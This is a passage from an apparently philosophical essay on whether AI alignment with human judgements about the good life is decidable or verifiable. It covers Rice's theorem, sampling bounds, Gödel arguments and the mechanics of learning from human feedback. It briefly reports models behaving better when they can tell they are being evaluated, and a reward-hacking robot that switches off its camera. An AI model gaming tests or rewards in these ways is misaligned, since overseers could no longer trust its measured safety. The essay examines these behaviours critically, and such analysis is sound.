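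Rice's theorem applies because some programs meet this condition, others don't, and whether a program meets it depends only on what it outputs. Melo and colleagues also adapt the proof of the halting theorem. For any supposed verifier, they describe a system that runs the verifier on the system's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

Outer alignment is the problem of finding the right judge function, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to satisfy it. Melo and colleagues assume that outer alignment is already solved. A supporter of P2, the premise that no algorithm produces judgements about the good life, will object to this. If we had a judge program that reliably recognised good advice, we could write another program that went through all possible answers, shortest first, and gave the first one the judge accepted. The search would always end,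 because the judge accepts at least one answer to every question. The program would be extremely slow, but it would be aligned by definition. So wherever the assumptions of Melo and colleagues hold, an aligned system exists.

They themselves propose a faster method, a filter that runs the judge on each output of a network and replaces anything the judge rejects with something it accepts. For many safety rules, the replacement could be a polite refusal. But a judge that requires good advice about leaving a job might reject a refusal, and the designers would then need another source of good advice.

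Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build guarantees into systems from the start, instead of checking them after training. Developers would begin with simple components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This could produce infinitely many aligned systems without a general checker. For example, if a network that recognises cats is supposed to output a probability, a final step that forces every number into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees this, whatever the rest of the network does. It is much harder to imagine what the components of good advice would be, or how to combine them so that the advice stays good.

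They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop, which they argue would make its alignment decidable. That guarantee is not enough, because the railway software in the proof by Englert and colleagues always stops, yet its safety is undecidable. Checking every case can decide alignment only if the possible inputs are also limited.

### Networks of a fixed size

Deployed language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, and they compute with finite numerical precision. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that models with these limits are not Turing-complete, meaning they cannot carry out every computation that a Turing machine can. Agarwal uses Rice's theorem to argue that alignment is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. For feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers once, the paper relies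 on earlier proofs that checking even simple properties is NP-hard, so the obstacle is intractability rather than undecidability.

Agarwal argues that no verifier can run in a reasonable time without ever certifying a misaligned system or rejecting an aligned one. A verifier can meet any two of these three conditions. An exact verifier may take exponentially long, and a fast, cautious one may certify a system only for some of its inputs. A fast verifier that scores systems on a benchmark will sometimes certify a misaligned one.

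To show the limits of testing, Agarwal imagines a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the range, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. Their outputs differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, so tests outside that range cannot distinguish them.

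However, a single test at 0.05 would tell them apart, and anyone who could read the program could look up the threshold. The argument is more convincing for a large network, where testers do not know which inputs matter. Even then, it limits only verifiers that look only at outputs. A verifier that can read the network's internal numbers may be able to draw conclusions about infinitely many inputs at once.

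Agarwal tried a method of this kind on a tiny network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 for every point in a square. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for larger ones. Agarwal takes this to confirm the theoretical limit. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have been below 0.5 in part of the square, in which case the method should not have certified the whole square anyway.

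Other results concern transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a given transformer answer "yes". This is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study, but decidable if the numbers inside the transformer have a fixed length, as they do in real computers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that similar questions about another simplified kind of transformer are decidable but extremely hard. Under standard assumptions, the time required grows as an exponential of an exponential. One reason is that there are fairly small transformers that answer "yes" only to inputs far too long for anyone to type. Limiting inputs to 1,000 words would exclude these, so the proof does not show that checking a model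 with such a limit would be equally hard.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment is not solvable even after we have agreed on a target, citing Agarwal and Bergsträßer and colleagues. He accepts that the results he cites are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. He therefore defends a weaker claim than his title suggests, which is that nobody can generally guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. Similar worst-case results apply to ordinary software, yet programmers can prove that a particular sorting program always sorts correctly. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model gives good advice, but the theorems do not show that such a proof is impossible for every model.

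### Testing a model with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and takes inputs of 1,000 tokens. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Because this number is finite, a program could in principle run the model on every input and pass the outputs to a computable judge. If the model's outputs are partly random, the program could treat the random numbers as part of the input. Whether the model satisfies the judge is therefore decidable. But a computer that had tested a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

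Random sampling takes much less computation. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of passing 30,000 tests is about 5%, so if a model passes them all, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1 input in 10,000. This result doesn't depend on the total number of possible inputs, which is 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

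According to *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which Großmann also cites, impossibility results about perfect safety carry over, under general conditions, to cases where we allow a small error rate. That may be true of proofs that have to be right every time, but if we accept a small chance that the sample misleads us, 30,000 tests give us useful information about a model that nobody could check exhaustively.

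A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. Großmann points out that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. At this rate, a model that answers 10 million questions a day could fail 1,000 times daily. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose that one question in 50,000 comes from someone whose father uses requests for help to control her, and that the model answers all of these questions badly. Its overall failure rate could still be well below 1 in 10,000, and there is a 55% chance that 30,000 random tests would include none of them. Testers could sample this kind of question separately, but only if they had thought of it. If many more people in this situation started using the model, its failure rate would rise even though the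 model had not changed.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, because hostile users, new conditions or the system itself may bring out behaviour that the evaluation missed. A model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which could make them look safer than they were.

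Finally, somebody has to decide whether each answer was a failure. If reviewers notice only half of the bad answers, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000. Even a careful reviewer may not know for years whether advice about how to live was good.

### Agents with tools and memory

An AI agent uses a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or saving a file, receives the result and chooses again. Melo and colleagues point out that developers can make each run of the model stop by limiting the length of its output, but the loop might still continue forever. A judge designed to evaluate a single output might then never receive a final result. If the agent could also save and reread unlimited notes, it could in principle simulate any Turing machine, and Rice's theorem would apply.

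However, no real agent has unlimited memory. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states. Even a million bits, enough for about 20,000 words of plain text, allows around 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ states. So agents still fall under the finite case in principle, but checking them exhaustively is even more hopeless than checking the model with 1,000-token inputs. Small failure rates also matter more for agents, because errors can occur at every step. If each of an agent's 100 steps has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, something will go wrong in about 1% of its tasks.

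Agents also act on a world that is not part of their code. Whether an agent should email the woman's employer to ask for unpaid leave depends on how the employer will react. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a safety specification with a model of the world and a verifier. Großmann objects that its guarantees depend on the model being accurate, which is a strong assumption when circumstances keep changing. This would be a problem even if the agent's code were simple enough to check completely.

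Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite memory does not solve the problem. He accepts that an exhaustive search could settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but points out that no algorithm can settle whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems, and an AI that rewrites its own code might turn into any of them. He also proves, under certain conditions, that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a rewrite will preserve a safety property. He concludes that we can certify a system's safety permanently only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

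That conclusion does not follow, because a particular system may change in a way that is easy to analyse. Suppose a system adds new knowledge to its code every day but always passes its answers through a filter that it cannot alter. Its behaviour keeps changing, but we can prove that it will never give an answer the filter rejects. The undecidability result does not apply to this system on its own. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

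### Proof, trust and the good life

These results concern the last of the five meanings of "non-computable", that nobody can verify a machine's judgement. They do not depend on what the judge is looking for. Rice's theorem would apply in the same way if the judge only checked that a system never printed the letter X, so we can't use it to learn what makes a life go well or whether a program could recognise a good life.

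A critic could still use the results by strengthening P4, the premise that a system is aligned to the good life only if it can produce the judgements in question. The stronger premise would also require that someone can prove the system will always produce them. Most AI systems would probably fail this test, but so would every human adviser. The woman has no proof that her oldest friend will always advise her well, and relies on what she knows of the friend's character and past advice.

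We have good reasons to demand more evidence from a machine than from a friend. A trained network may be more likely to have learned a different rule from ours, as Wittgenstein's pupil did. A widely used model could also make the same mistake with thousands of people before anyone noticed, while a friend's bad advice affects only a few.

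## Whether human judgement is itself computable

Some people give wise advice about how to live. If human judgement is a computable process, then some algorithm would give the woman with the ailing father the same advice as her wisest friend, and P2, the premise that no algorithm produces judgements about the good life, would be false. A defender of P2 therefore needs an argument that human judgement is not computable, because we cannot tell just by listening to the friend.

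If P2 means only that no algorithm gets every case right, people may share this limit with machines. But critics of AI usually want P2 to describe a difference between people and machines.

Some arguments for such a difference are meant to show that people reach verdicts no algorithm would return, and others only that people reach their verdicts by a method no algorithm uses. A calculator and a child can both work out that 7 × 8 is 56, even if the child does it by picturing boxes of eggs. If producing a judgement means returning the right verdict, a difference in method does not support P2.

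### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

In 1936, the year Turing described his machines, the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed another definition of what a person can calculate by following a fixed method. The two definitions are equivalent. The Church-Turing thesis is that they are correct, meaning that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate with a pencil, unlimited paper and a method that requires no insight. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "a fixed method" is an informal idea, but the other definitions mathematicians have tried cover the same functions.

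The thesis concerns what a person can do by following instructions, as the people employed as "computers" in 1936 did when they calculated. It does not imply that brains compute. To apply it to the friend's advice, we would have to assume that she reaches her advice by a fixed method, which defenders of P2 deny.

The physical Church-Turing thesis is the much stronger claim that a Turing machine can compute every physical process. If this is true, and the friend's thinking is a physical process in her brain and body, some program could compute what she would say. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) reject the physical thesis in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They argue that people who treat the brain as a computer commit the "equivalence fallacy" by mistaking a theory about human clerks for a theory about nature. They also point out that physical processes are rarely as discrete and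 deterministic as algorithms.

This is a reasonable warning, but P2 could be false even if the brain is not a computer. A program can forecast tomorrow's rain although the atmosphere is not running a program. The more interesting form of P2 would be false if a program could give advice as good as the friend's, and an approximate simulation might be enough for that. However, nobody has proved the physical thesis, so it can't disprove P2 either.

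### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorems

The best-known argument that people can do something no algorithm can do relies on two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

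The British philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some machine is a complete model of a human mind. It can then produce truths of arithmetic, because people can.
2. The machine has a finite number of types of operation and starting assumptions. We could write these down as rules and axioms, so the statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
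3. Gödel's method gives us a sentence, G, which in effect states "This sentence cannot be proved in this system."
4. If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, it does not prove G, and the machine cannot produce G as true.
5. But we can see that G is true, because G states only that the system cannot prove it.
6. So a mind can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

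Adding G to the machine's axioms, an obvious response, makes a different machine with a new sentence that it cannot prove. The same happens if we give the machine a rule for adding an endless series of such sentences. Lucas compares the argument to a game in which his opponent first proposes a definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

The standard objection is that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. A machine can prove this conditional statement too. To assert G itself, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to be a model of his own mind, he has to know that his own reasoning is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, he could not prove this if he were a consistent machine. Lucas therefore needs to know something about himself that the machine can't prove about itself, and he can't assume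 that he does.

Lucas replies that people's contradictions are mistakes, which we drop when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. He also thinks that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But an assumption we cannot avoid might still be false. Lucas himself mentions an early version of set theory that seemed to be common sense and turned out to contain a contradiction. The people who accepted it did not assert that 2 + 2 = 5, so our not asserting such things doesn't prove that we are consistent.

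The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a different objection from Paul Benacerraf, who argued that if we are machines, our program may be too complicated for us to find its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him find it.

The physicist Roger Penrose published a new version of the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove it, even though F′ is supposed to capture everything I can know. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures his reasoning.

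The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim that I know I am sound, and he argues that this claim leads to a contradiction on its own. Mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose replies that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that Penrose never makes clear what "unassailable" means.

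Gödel was more cautious than either Lucas or Penrose. In 1951 he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. The philosopher Peter Koellner notes that Gödel did not argue that his theorems alone ruled out a mechanical mind. Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, also argues that the theorems do not imply that the mind is non-computational. Popular writers are often less careful. VoegelinView's *The Crack in Everything* infers from Gödel's theorem that consciousness must be free and non-algorithmic to function, but the theorem is about formal systems, not consciousness.

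### What the Gödel argument would mean for ethics

Lucas's conclusion is at least about verdicts, as P2 requires, because he claims that people can assert a truth that the machine cannot. But this truth belongs to arithmetic. The woman's friend may give excellent advice without having heard of Gödel, and a machine that could not assert its own Gödel sentence might still give the same advice.

Lucas allows that we could build a machine to "simulate any desired piece of mind-like behaviour". He denies only that one machine could simulate every piece. Advising people about their jobs and parents may be one such piece, in which case a machine could do it even if Lucas is right about minds in general.

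In a footnote, Lucas mentions that he had used a similar type of argument in an earlier article, "The Lesbian Rule", named after the bendable lead ruler that Aristotle compared with equity. The argument does resemble one in ethics, since McDowell also expects any set of rules to get some case wrong. But Gödel gave a method for constructing an unprovable sentence for any suitable formal system. Nobody has a similar method for constructing a moral case that a given algorithm will get wrong, except by hiding a difficult program inside the case, as Englert and colleagues did with the railway software.

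Another objection to Lucas is that everything a person ever says is finite, so someone could in principle program all of it into a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to David Boyer. Lucas replied that he was concerned with what a living person can do, not only what they happen to do. This is a good reply, because the woman could not learn from a record of all her friend's past advice what the friend would have said if her father had been kinder. But it does not show that no algorithm could answer that question.

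### Skilled coping

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his criticism of AI on everyday skill instead of mathematical logic. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that intelligence consists in applying rules to stored facts. With his brother Stuart, he later described how people become experts. A learner driver may change gear at a speed her instructor gave her. An experienced driver changes gear when the engine sounds and feels right, and may drive worse if she tries to follow the rule again. Dreyfus called this absorbed, unreflective skill "coping", and the brothers thought that ethical expertise develops the same way.

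Dreyfus was right that many human skills are hard to capture in explicit rules, and the researchers he criticised had underestimated the difficulty. But he described how experts reach their responses, which does not show that no algorithm could respond as they do. Neural networks that recognise faces are algorithms, and they do not look up written rules either.

Dreyfus recognised that neural networks avoided part of his criticism. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he later objected that a network might generalise from its examples differently from us unless it shared our needs, emotions and kind of body. This is a claim about verdicts, so it bears on P2. But like the similar worry that McDowell's account raises, it is a prediction about which systems will go wrong, not a proof that all of them must.

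### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues think that algorithms cannot pick out what is relevant to a problem, which an organism must do before it can apply any rule. An algorithm works in what they call a "small world", where someone has already defined the possible inputs, actions and goals. Organisms live in a "large world", where any number of features might matter and most problems are poorly defined.

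Their main argument is that finding the relevant features of a situation by algorithm leads to an infinite regress. A program needs a defined set of features to search, but deciding what belongs in that set is another problem of relevance, which needs its own search, and so on. A programmer could not define one set for all situations either, because the features that matter in different situations have nothing in common that makes them relevant.

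The regress is a problem for a program that must justify every choice of what to consider by an earlier search. Organisms avoid it because they start with inherited responses. Jaeger and colleagues describe a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison because evolution preserved the responses that had worked for its ancestors. Training can have a similar effect on a network, which is why nobody has to list the features that matter for recognising a face.

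Jaeger and colleagues reply that a programmer still has to provide the frame, including the form of the input and the training target. This is true, but a language model's input is text, which can describe almost any consideration. The fixed frame seems more likely to cause trouble when something important is hard to put into words or nobody thinks to mention it.

Their second argument builds on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. A living cell makes its own parts, and each part exists only because the others help to make it. Rosen conjectured that no computational model can completely capture a system with this circular organisation. If he is right, living things are counterexamples to the physical Church-Turing thesis.

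Even if Rosen was right, his conclusion supports P2 only weakly. It applies to bacteria as much as to wise people, yet a simple program can predict roughly how a bacterium will swim. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic or approximate the behaviour of organisms and deny only that they can capture it completely. This suggests that a simulation would go wrong somewhere, but it does not show that the errors would affect the advice that matters to the woman.

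Jaeger and colleagues also argue that nothing can be relevant to a system that does not want anything, and that only living things, which can die, have goals of their own. But the woman needs to know what is relevant to *her* life. A good adviser who does not care about music can still recognise that her music lessons matter to her, so a machine that does not care about anything might be able to as well.

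### Practical wisdom as a rational power

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons start from Aristotle's distinction between natural and full virtue. People with natural virtue have good habits and want to do the right thing. People with full virtue also have practical wisdom, so they can tell what the right thing is when habits are not enough. Groff and Symons allow, for the sake of argument, that an AI system could learn to behave as well as a "nice teenager", but they deny that it could ever behave like a wise adult.

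In one example, Groff and Symons describe a man who has always wanted to see the rock band Primus. Going to a concert would mean staying away overnight, but he has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day. Some of us would forgive him for breaking the promise, but Groff and Symons expect a machine to behave like an adolescent who bangs on the table and insists that a promise is a promise.

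Groff and Symons think the machine's difficulty is that it cannot rank different kinds of value. A hospital allocating scarce treatment may need to balance respect for each patient against fairness to everyone. Developers could train a machine on examples of respect and of fairness, but it would still have to rank the two principles. It might learn to do this from a third set of examples, but Groff and Symons ask whether that ability would also need ranking against others.

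This argument does concern verdicts, and it would support P2 if it worked. But developers do not need to train each principle separately and then find another principle to rank them. They could show the system whole cases, each with a wise person's verdict, and the system might learn how the balance between principles changes from case to case. It would then have no separate rule for ranking respect and fairness, but according to Groff and Symons, wise people do not have one either.

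Their main technical example is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained in 2022 to follow rules such as not lying and not pretending to have a body. They report that Sparrow could not settle conflicts between its rules. This failure in one early system is weak evidence about every system anyone could train.

Groff and Symons also argue more generally from the way a wise person judges. They hold that practical wisdom is a power that no set of regular sequences, whether certain or probable, can describe. They say this is true by definition. If it is, a machine that gave the same advice as a wise person in every situation would still lack practical wisdom. They acknowledge that someone who insisted on describing practical wisdom as a regularity could say only that it "reliably identifies the correct course of action". A machine that did this would return the right verdicts, so P2 would be false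 on that reading even if Groff and Symons were right that the machine was not wise.

### Caring and being alive

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that today's AI systems cannot care about anything because they are not alive. His argument depends on a physical difference between brains and digital computers. A transistor's electrical state fluctuates slightly, but engineers design computers to ignore these fluctuations so that a program runs the same way on any suitable machine. Kiefer thinks living things use such fluctuations. In his view, their thoughts and desires are inseparable from the physical activity of their bodies, and this is what makes desire possible.

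Kiefer connects desire with entropy, which he uses to measure how varied or uncertain a system's states are. A living thing's structure limits what it can do, but within those limits the living thing tends towards variety. He thinks this tendency explains why animals explore and why people can revise even their basic goals. A digital agent has no such tendency, so he expects it to pursue whatever reward its programmers have defined, even by cheating. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

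Kiefer is writing about motivation. He assumes that the brain is an analogue computer and does not claim that it does anything uncomputable. He also accepts that training on human ratings has been effective at controlling how AI systems behave. An adviser that cared about nothing could still, in principle, be right about the woman's job, just as a tide table can be right about the tide.

Kiefer's best argument is that if a system only appears to have values, we have no good reason to trust that the appearance will last in new situations. This is a serious concern about relying on AI systems, but caring in his sense would not be enough to remove it. He admits that on his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, yet we could not rely on them for advice. He also thinks that people might build machines with real motivation by using different hardware, so his argument does not rule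 out aligned AI in general.

### Machines that can ask

P3, the premise that an AI system does only what some algorithm does, is open to doubt because AI systems can consult people. In 1939 Turing described a machine that can query an "oracle" during a calculation and continue with the answer. He did not explain how the oracle worked, except to say that it could not be a machine. With an oracle for the halting problem, a very simple program can determine whether any ordinary program stops by querying the oracle.

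Suppose the friend's judgement is uncomputable. We could write a short program that sends the woman's question to her friend and prints the reply. The program is an ordinary algorithm if we treat the reply as part of its input. But the program and the friend together turn questions into advice in a way no algorithm could. So if "AI system" includes the people it consults, P3 may be false, and the argument from P1 to P4 does not apply to such a system.

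In Lucas's debate with Benacerraf, if Lucas may use computers to help him find a machine's Gödel sentence, it seems fair to let the machine ask him whether the sentence is true. The machine could then produce the sentence.

Training on human ratings also puts a finite amount of human judgement into a machine. Once training ends and the system no longer consults anyone, it is an ordinary algorithm again and P3 applies. If human judgement is uncomputable, such a system cannot match it in every case, though it might in a great many. A system that keeps consulting people does not have this particular limit. It could also learn from events, such as whether the woman's father has another fall. Chang's proposed hiring system works similarly when it waits for the committee to commit itself.

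However, real people are poor substitutes for an oracle, which always gives the right answer. They get tired, disagree and sometimes say what they think the questioner wants to hear, so a system that depends on their judgement will share its faults.

This reply also does not challenge P2, and it concedes that people still make the judgements that matter. A program that only passes on the friend's advice has no wisdom of its own. P4 requires an aligned system to produce good judgements, and the program does so only if getting a judgement from someone else counts as producing it. Passing on advice may be enough for alignment, but many people hope for much more from AI.

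It is also not always practical to consult a person. A driverless car has no time to ask anyone in the half-second before it has to brake, and a widely used model cannot refer every question to a wise person. A more useful system would answer the easy questions itself and ask about the hard ones. But it would have to recognise which questions are hard, and it might treat the father's request for help as routine because it had missed the signs that he was controlling his daughter. A system that asked about everything would avoid that mistake, but the woman would gain little by using it instead of ringing her friend.

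## How AI systems learn values from human feedback

Many people can recognise good advice, though few could define it. If the woman with the ailing father showed her oldest friend two letters of advice, the friend could probably tell her which was better, even without a rule for choosing. Value learning relies on this ability. Developers collect people's choices and fit a model to them, so nobody has to write down what makes advice good.

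The main reply to P2, the premise that no algorithm produces judgements about the good life, is that AI systems can learn values from human feedback. Much of the support for P2 comes from the failure to write such judgements down as rules, but a training process doesn't need written rules.

### Early methods

Researchers were trying to teach programs people's values long before there were chatbots. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described how a program could use inverse reinforcement learning to work out a person's reward function from her actions. A reward function gives each action in each situation a score. If a driver always slows down near schools, the program might infer that she gives safety there a high score. Such programs usually assume that people choose the best action available, apart from random mistakes.

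Russell later proposed that machines should always work this way. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks explains the proposal using King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his daughter. Russell thinks any fixed goal could go wrong like this. He wants a machine's only goal to be satisfying human preferences, and he wants it to start out uncertain about what they are and learn them from what people do. A machine that is uncertain about what the woman wants has a reason to ask her before it sends her resignation letter.

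Sparks objects that some preferences are terrible, and that sometimes most people share them. Russell replies that cruel preferences carry less weight because they conflict with the victims' preferences, but Sparks thinks they should carry none. Sparks also points out that a machine might eventually become certain about what people prefer, and should then still be able to judge whether satisfying those preferences would be right. This is a good objection to Russell's choice of preferences as the target, but it does not support P2, and Sparks sees no reason to think that machines capable of moral judgement are impossible.

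An AI system can't learn much from watching people if they cannot do the task themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks where people can only recognise good performance. People watched pairs of video clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learning programs did, because a model of their preferences supplied the rest of the feedback.

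The people in these experiments could also say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues counted an equal pair as half a vote for each clip, but left the incomparable pairs out of the data. Any pairs that were "on a par", in Ruth Chang's sense, would therefore have been either left out or recorded as ties. The model still gave every clip a number, so it ranked even the pairs that people had said they could not compare.

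### Fitting a reward model

Developers now use the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with about 40 contractors.

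The process starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This model contains a lot of knowledge but is not very good at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name but then rambled about the governor of Florida, online gambling and plant breeders. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote these examples.

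Suppose the woman describes her situation to a model that has reached this stage. The next part of the training would work like this:

1. The model writes two answers. Answer A tells her that a good daughter would go. Answer B asks whether her father has often made such requests, and suggests that she try two months of unpaid leave before resigning.
2. A rater reads both answers and chooses B.
3. Developers adjust a second network, the reward model, so that it scores B higher than A.
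4. After many such comparisons, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its final layer changed so that it outputs a single number. It therefore starts with whatever the language model has learned about families and jobs, and does not have to learn everything from the ratings.

To fit the reward model, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. They generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers B is:

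P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(B) − *r*(A))))

This is the formula for noisy choices from the two-careers example, with β set to 1. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

| Score of B minus score of A | Predicted chance that a rater prefers B |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

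Training reduces a penalty equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores B one point higher than A, which means it gives B a probability of about 0.73. If the rater chooses B, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chooses A, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the model's scores more. Only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the model's predictions.

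A large gap in scores means that raters reliably choose one answer, not that it is much better. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer B, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether the other 27 thought the answers were almost equally good or thought that B would ruin the woman's life.

Reading a question takes time, so it is efficient to ask for several comparisons per question. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers to each question, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. They collected rankings for about 33,000 questions and other requests.

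### Training against the reward model

The language model now practises on new questions. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If developers did nothing else, the language model might drift into strange text that happened to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a method that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used. The training tries to make the average value of this expression as large as possible:

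*r*(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the question, y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 3 and has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 0.3 (0.1 × ln 20), which reduces the score to about 2.7.

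In the best possible result, each answer's final probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(*r*(x, y)/β), its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the starting model would give the woman answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B scores one point higher.

| β | How often the fully trained model gives answer B |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% |
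| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

The trained model's advice therefore depends on both the raters' choices and the text it learned from before the ratings. If the starting model has zero probability of suggesting unpaid leave, so does the trained model, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula to avoid needing a separate reward model. If we know how much more likely each answer has become, we can calculate the difference in reward between any two answers. This lets developers fit the language model directly to the raters' choices. Lambert reports that the method came out in May 2023 but became popular only after researchers found that it needed smaller training steps.

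InstructGPT clearly succeeded by the standard its developers had chosen. Contractors preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

### What the model approximates

A reward model approximates human judgement only in the sense that its average error is low on cases like those people rated. Its error has no guaranteed limit, unlike the error in using 3.14 for π, which we know is less than 0.002. The model may be badly wrong about an unusual case, and the average would hardly change.

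Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models for InstructGPT on contractors' choices. The models predicted those contractors' preferences with only 72.4% accuracy, and the preferences of contractors left out of the training data with 69.6% accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%. But the contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have.

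These figures cover all kinds of requests, nearly half of them for writing such as stories, so they do not show how well a reward model would judge advice about leaving a job. They show that the model could generalise to new people, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would handle new kinds of situation.

It also matters who does the rating. OpenAI chose contractors who did well on a test of their ability to identify harmful answers and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligned the model with the preferences of these contractors and the researchers, rather than with human values in general. They also warn that a contractor can misunderstand what a user wanted. A contractor who read the woman's question would never have met her father and would not find out whether she regretted following the advice.

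A reward model with 72% accuracy does not refute the strict form of P2, that no algorithm gets every case right. Learning from feedback challenges the claim that no algorithm judges well even in most cases, because it lets us look for one that does and measure how close we have come. But the method needs raters who can recognise good advice. Aristotle thought this takes experience, which a person paid to compare hundreds of answers may not have.

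### Feedback from models and written principles

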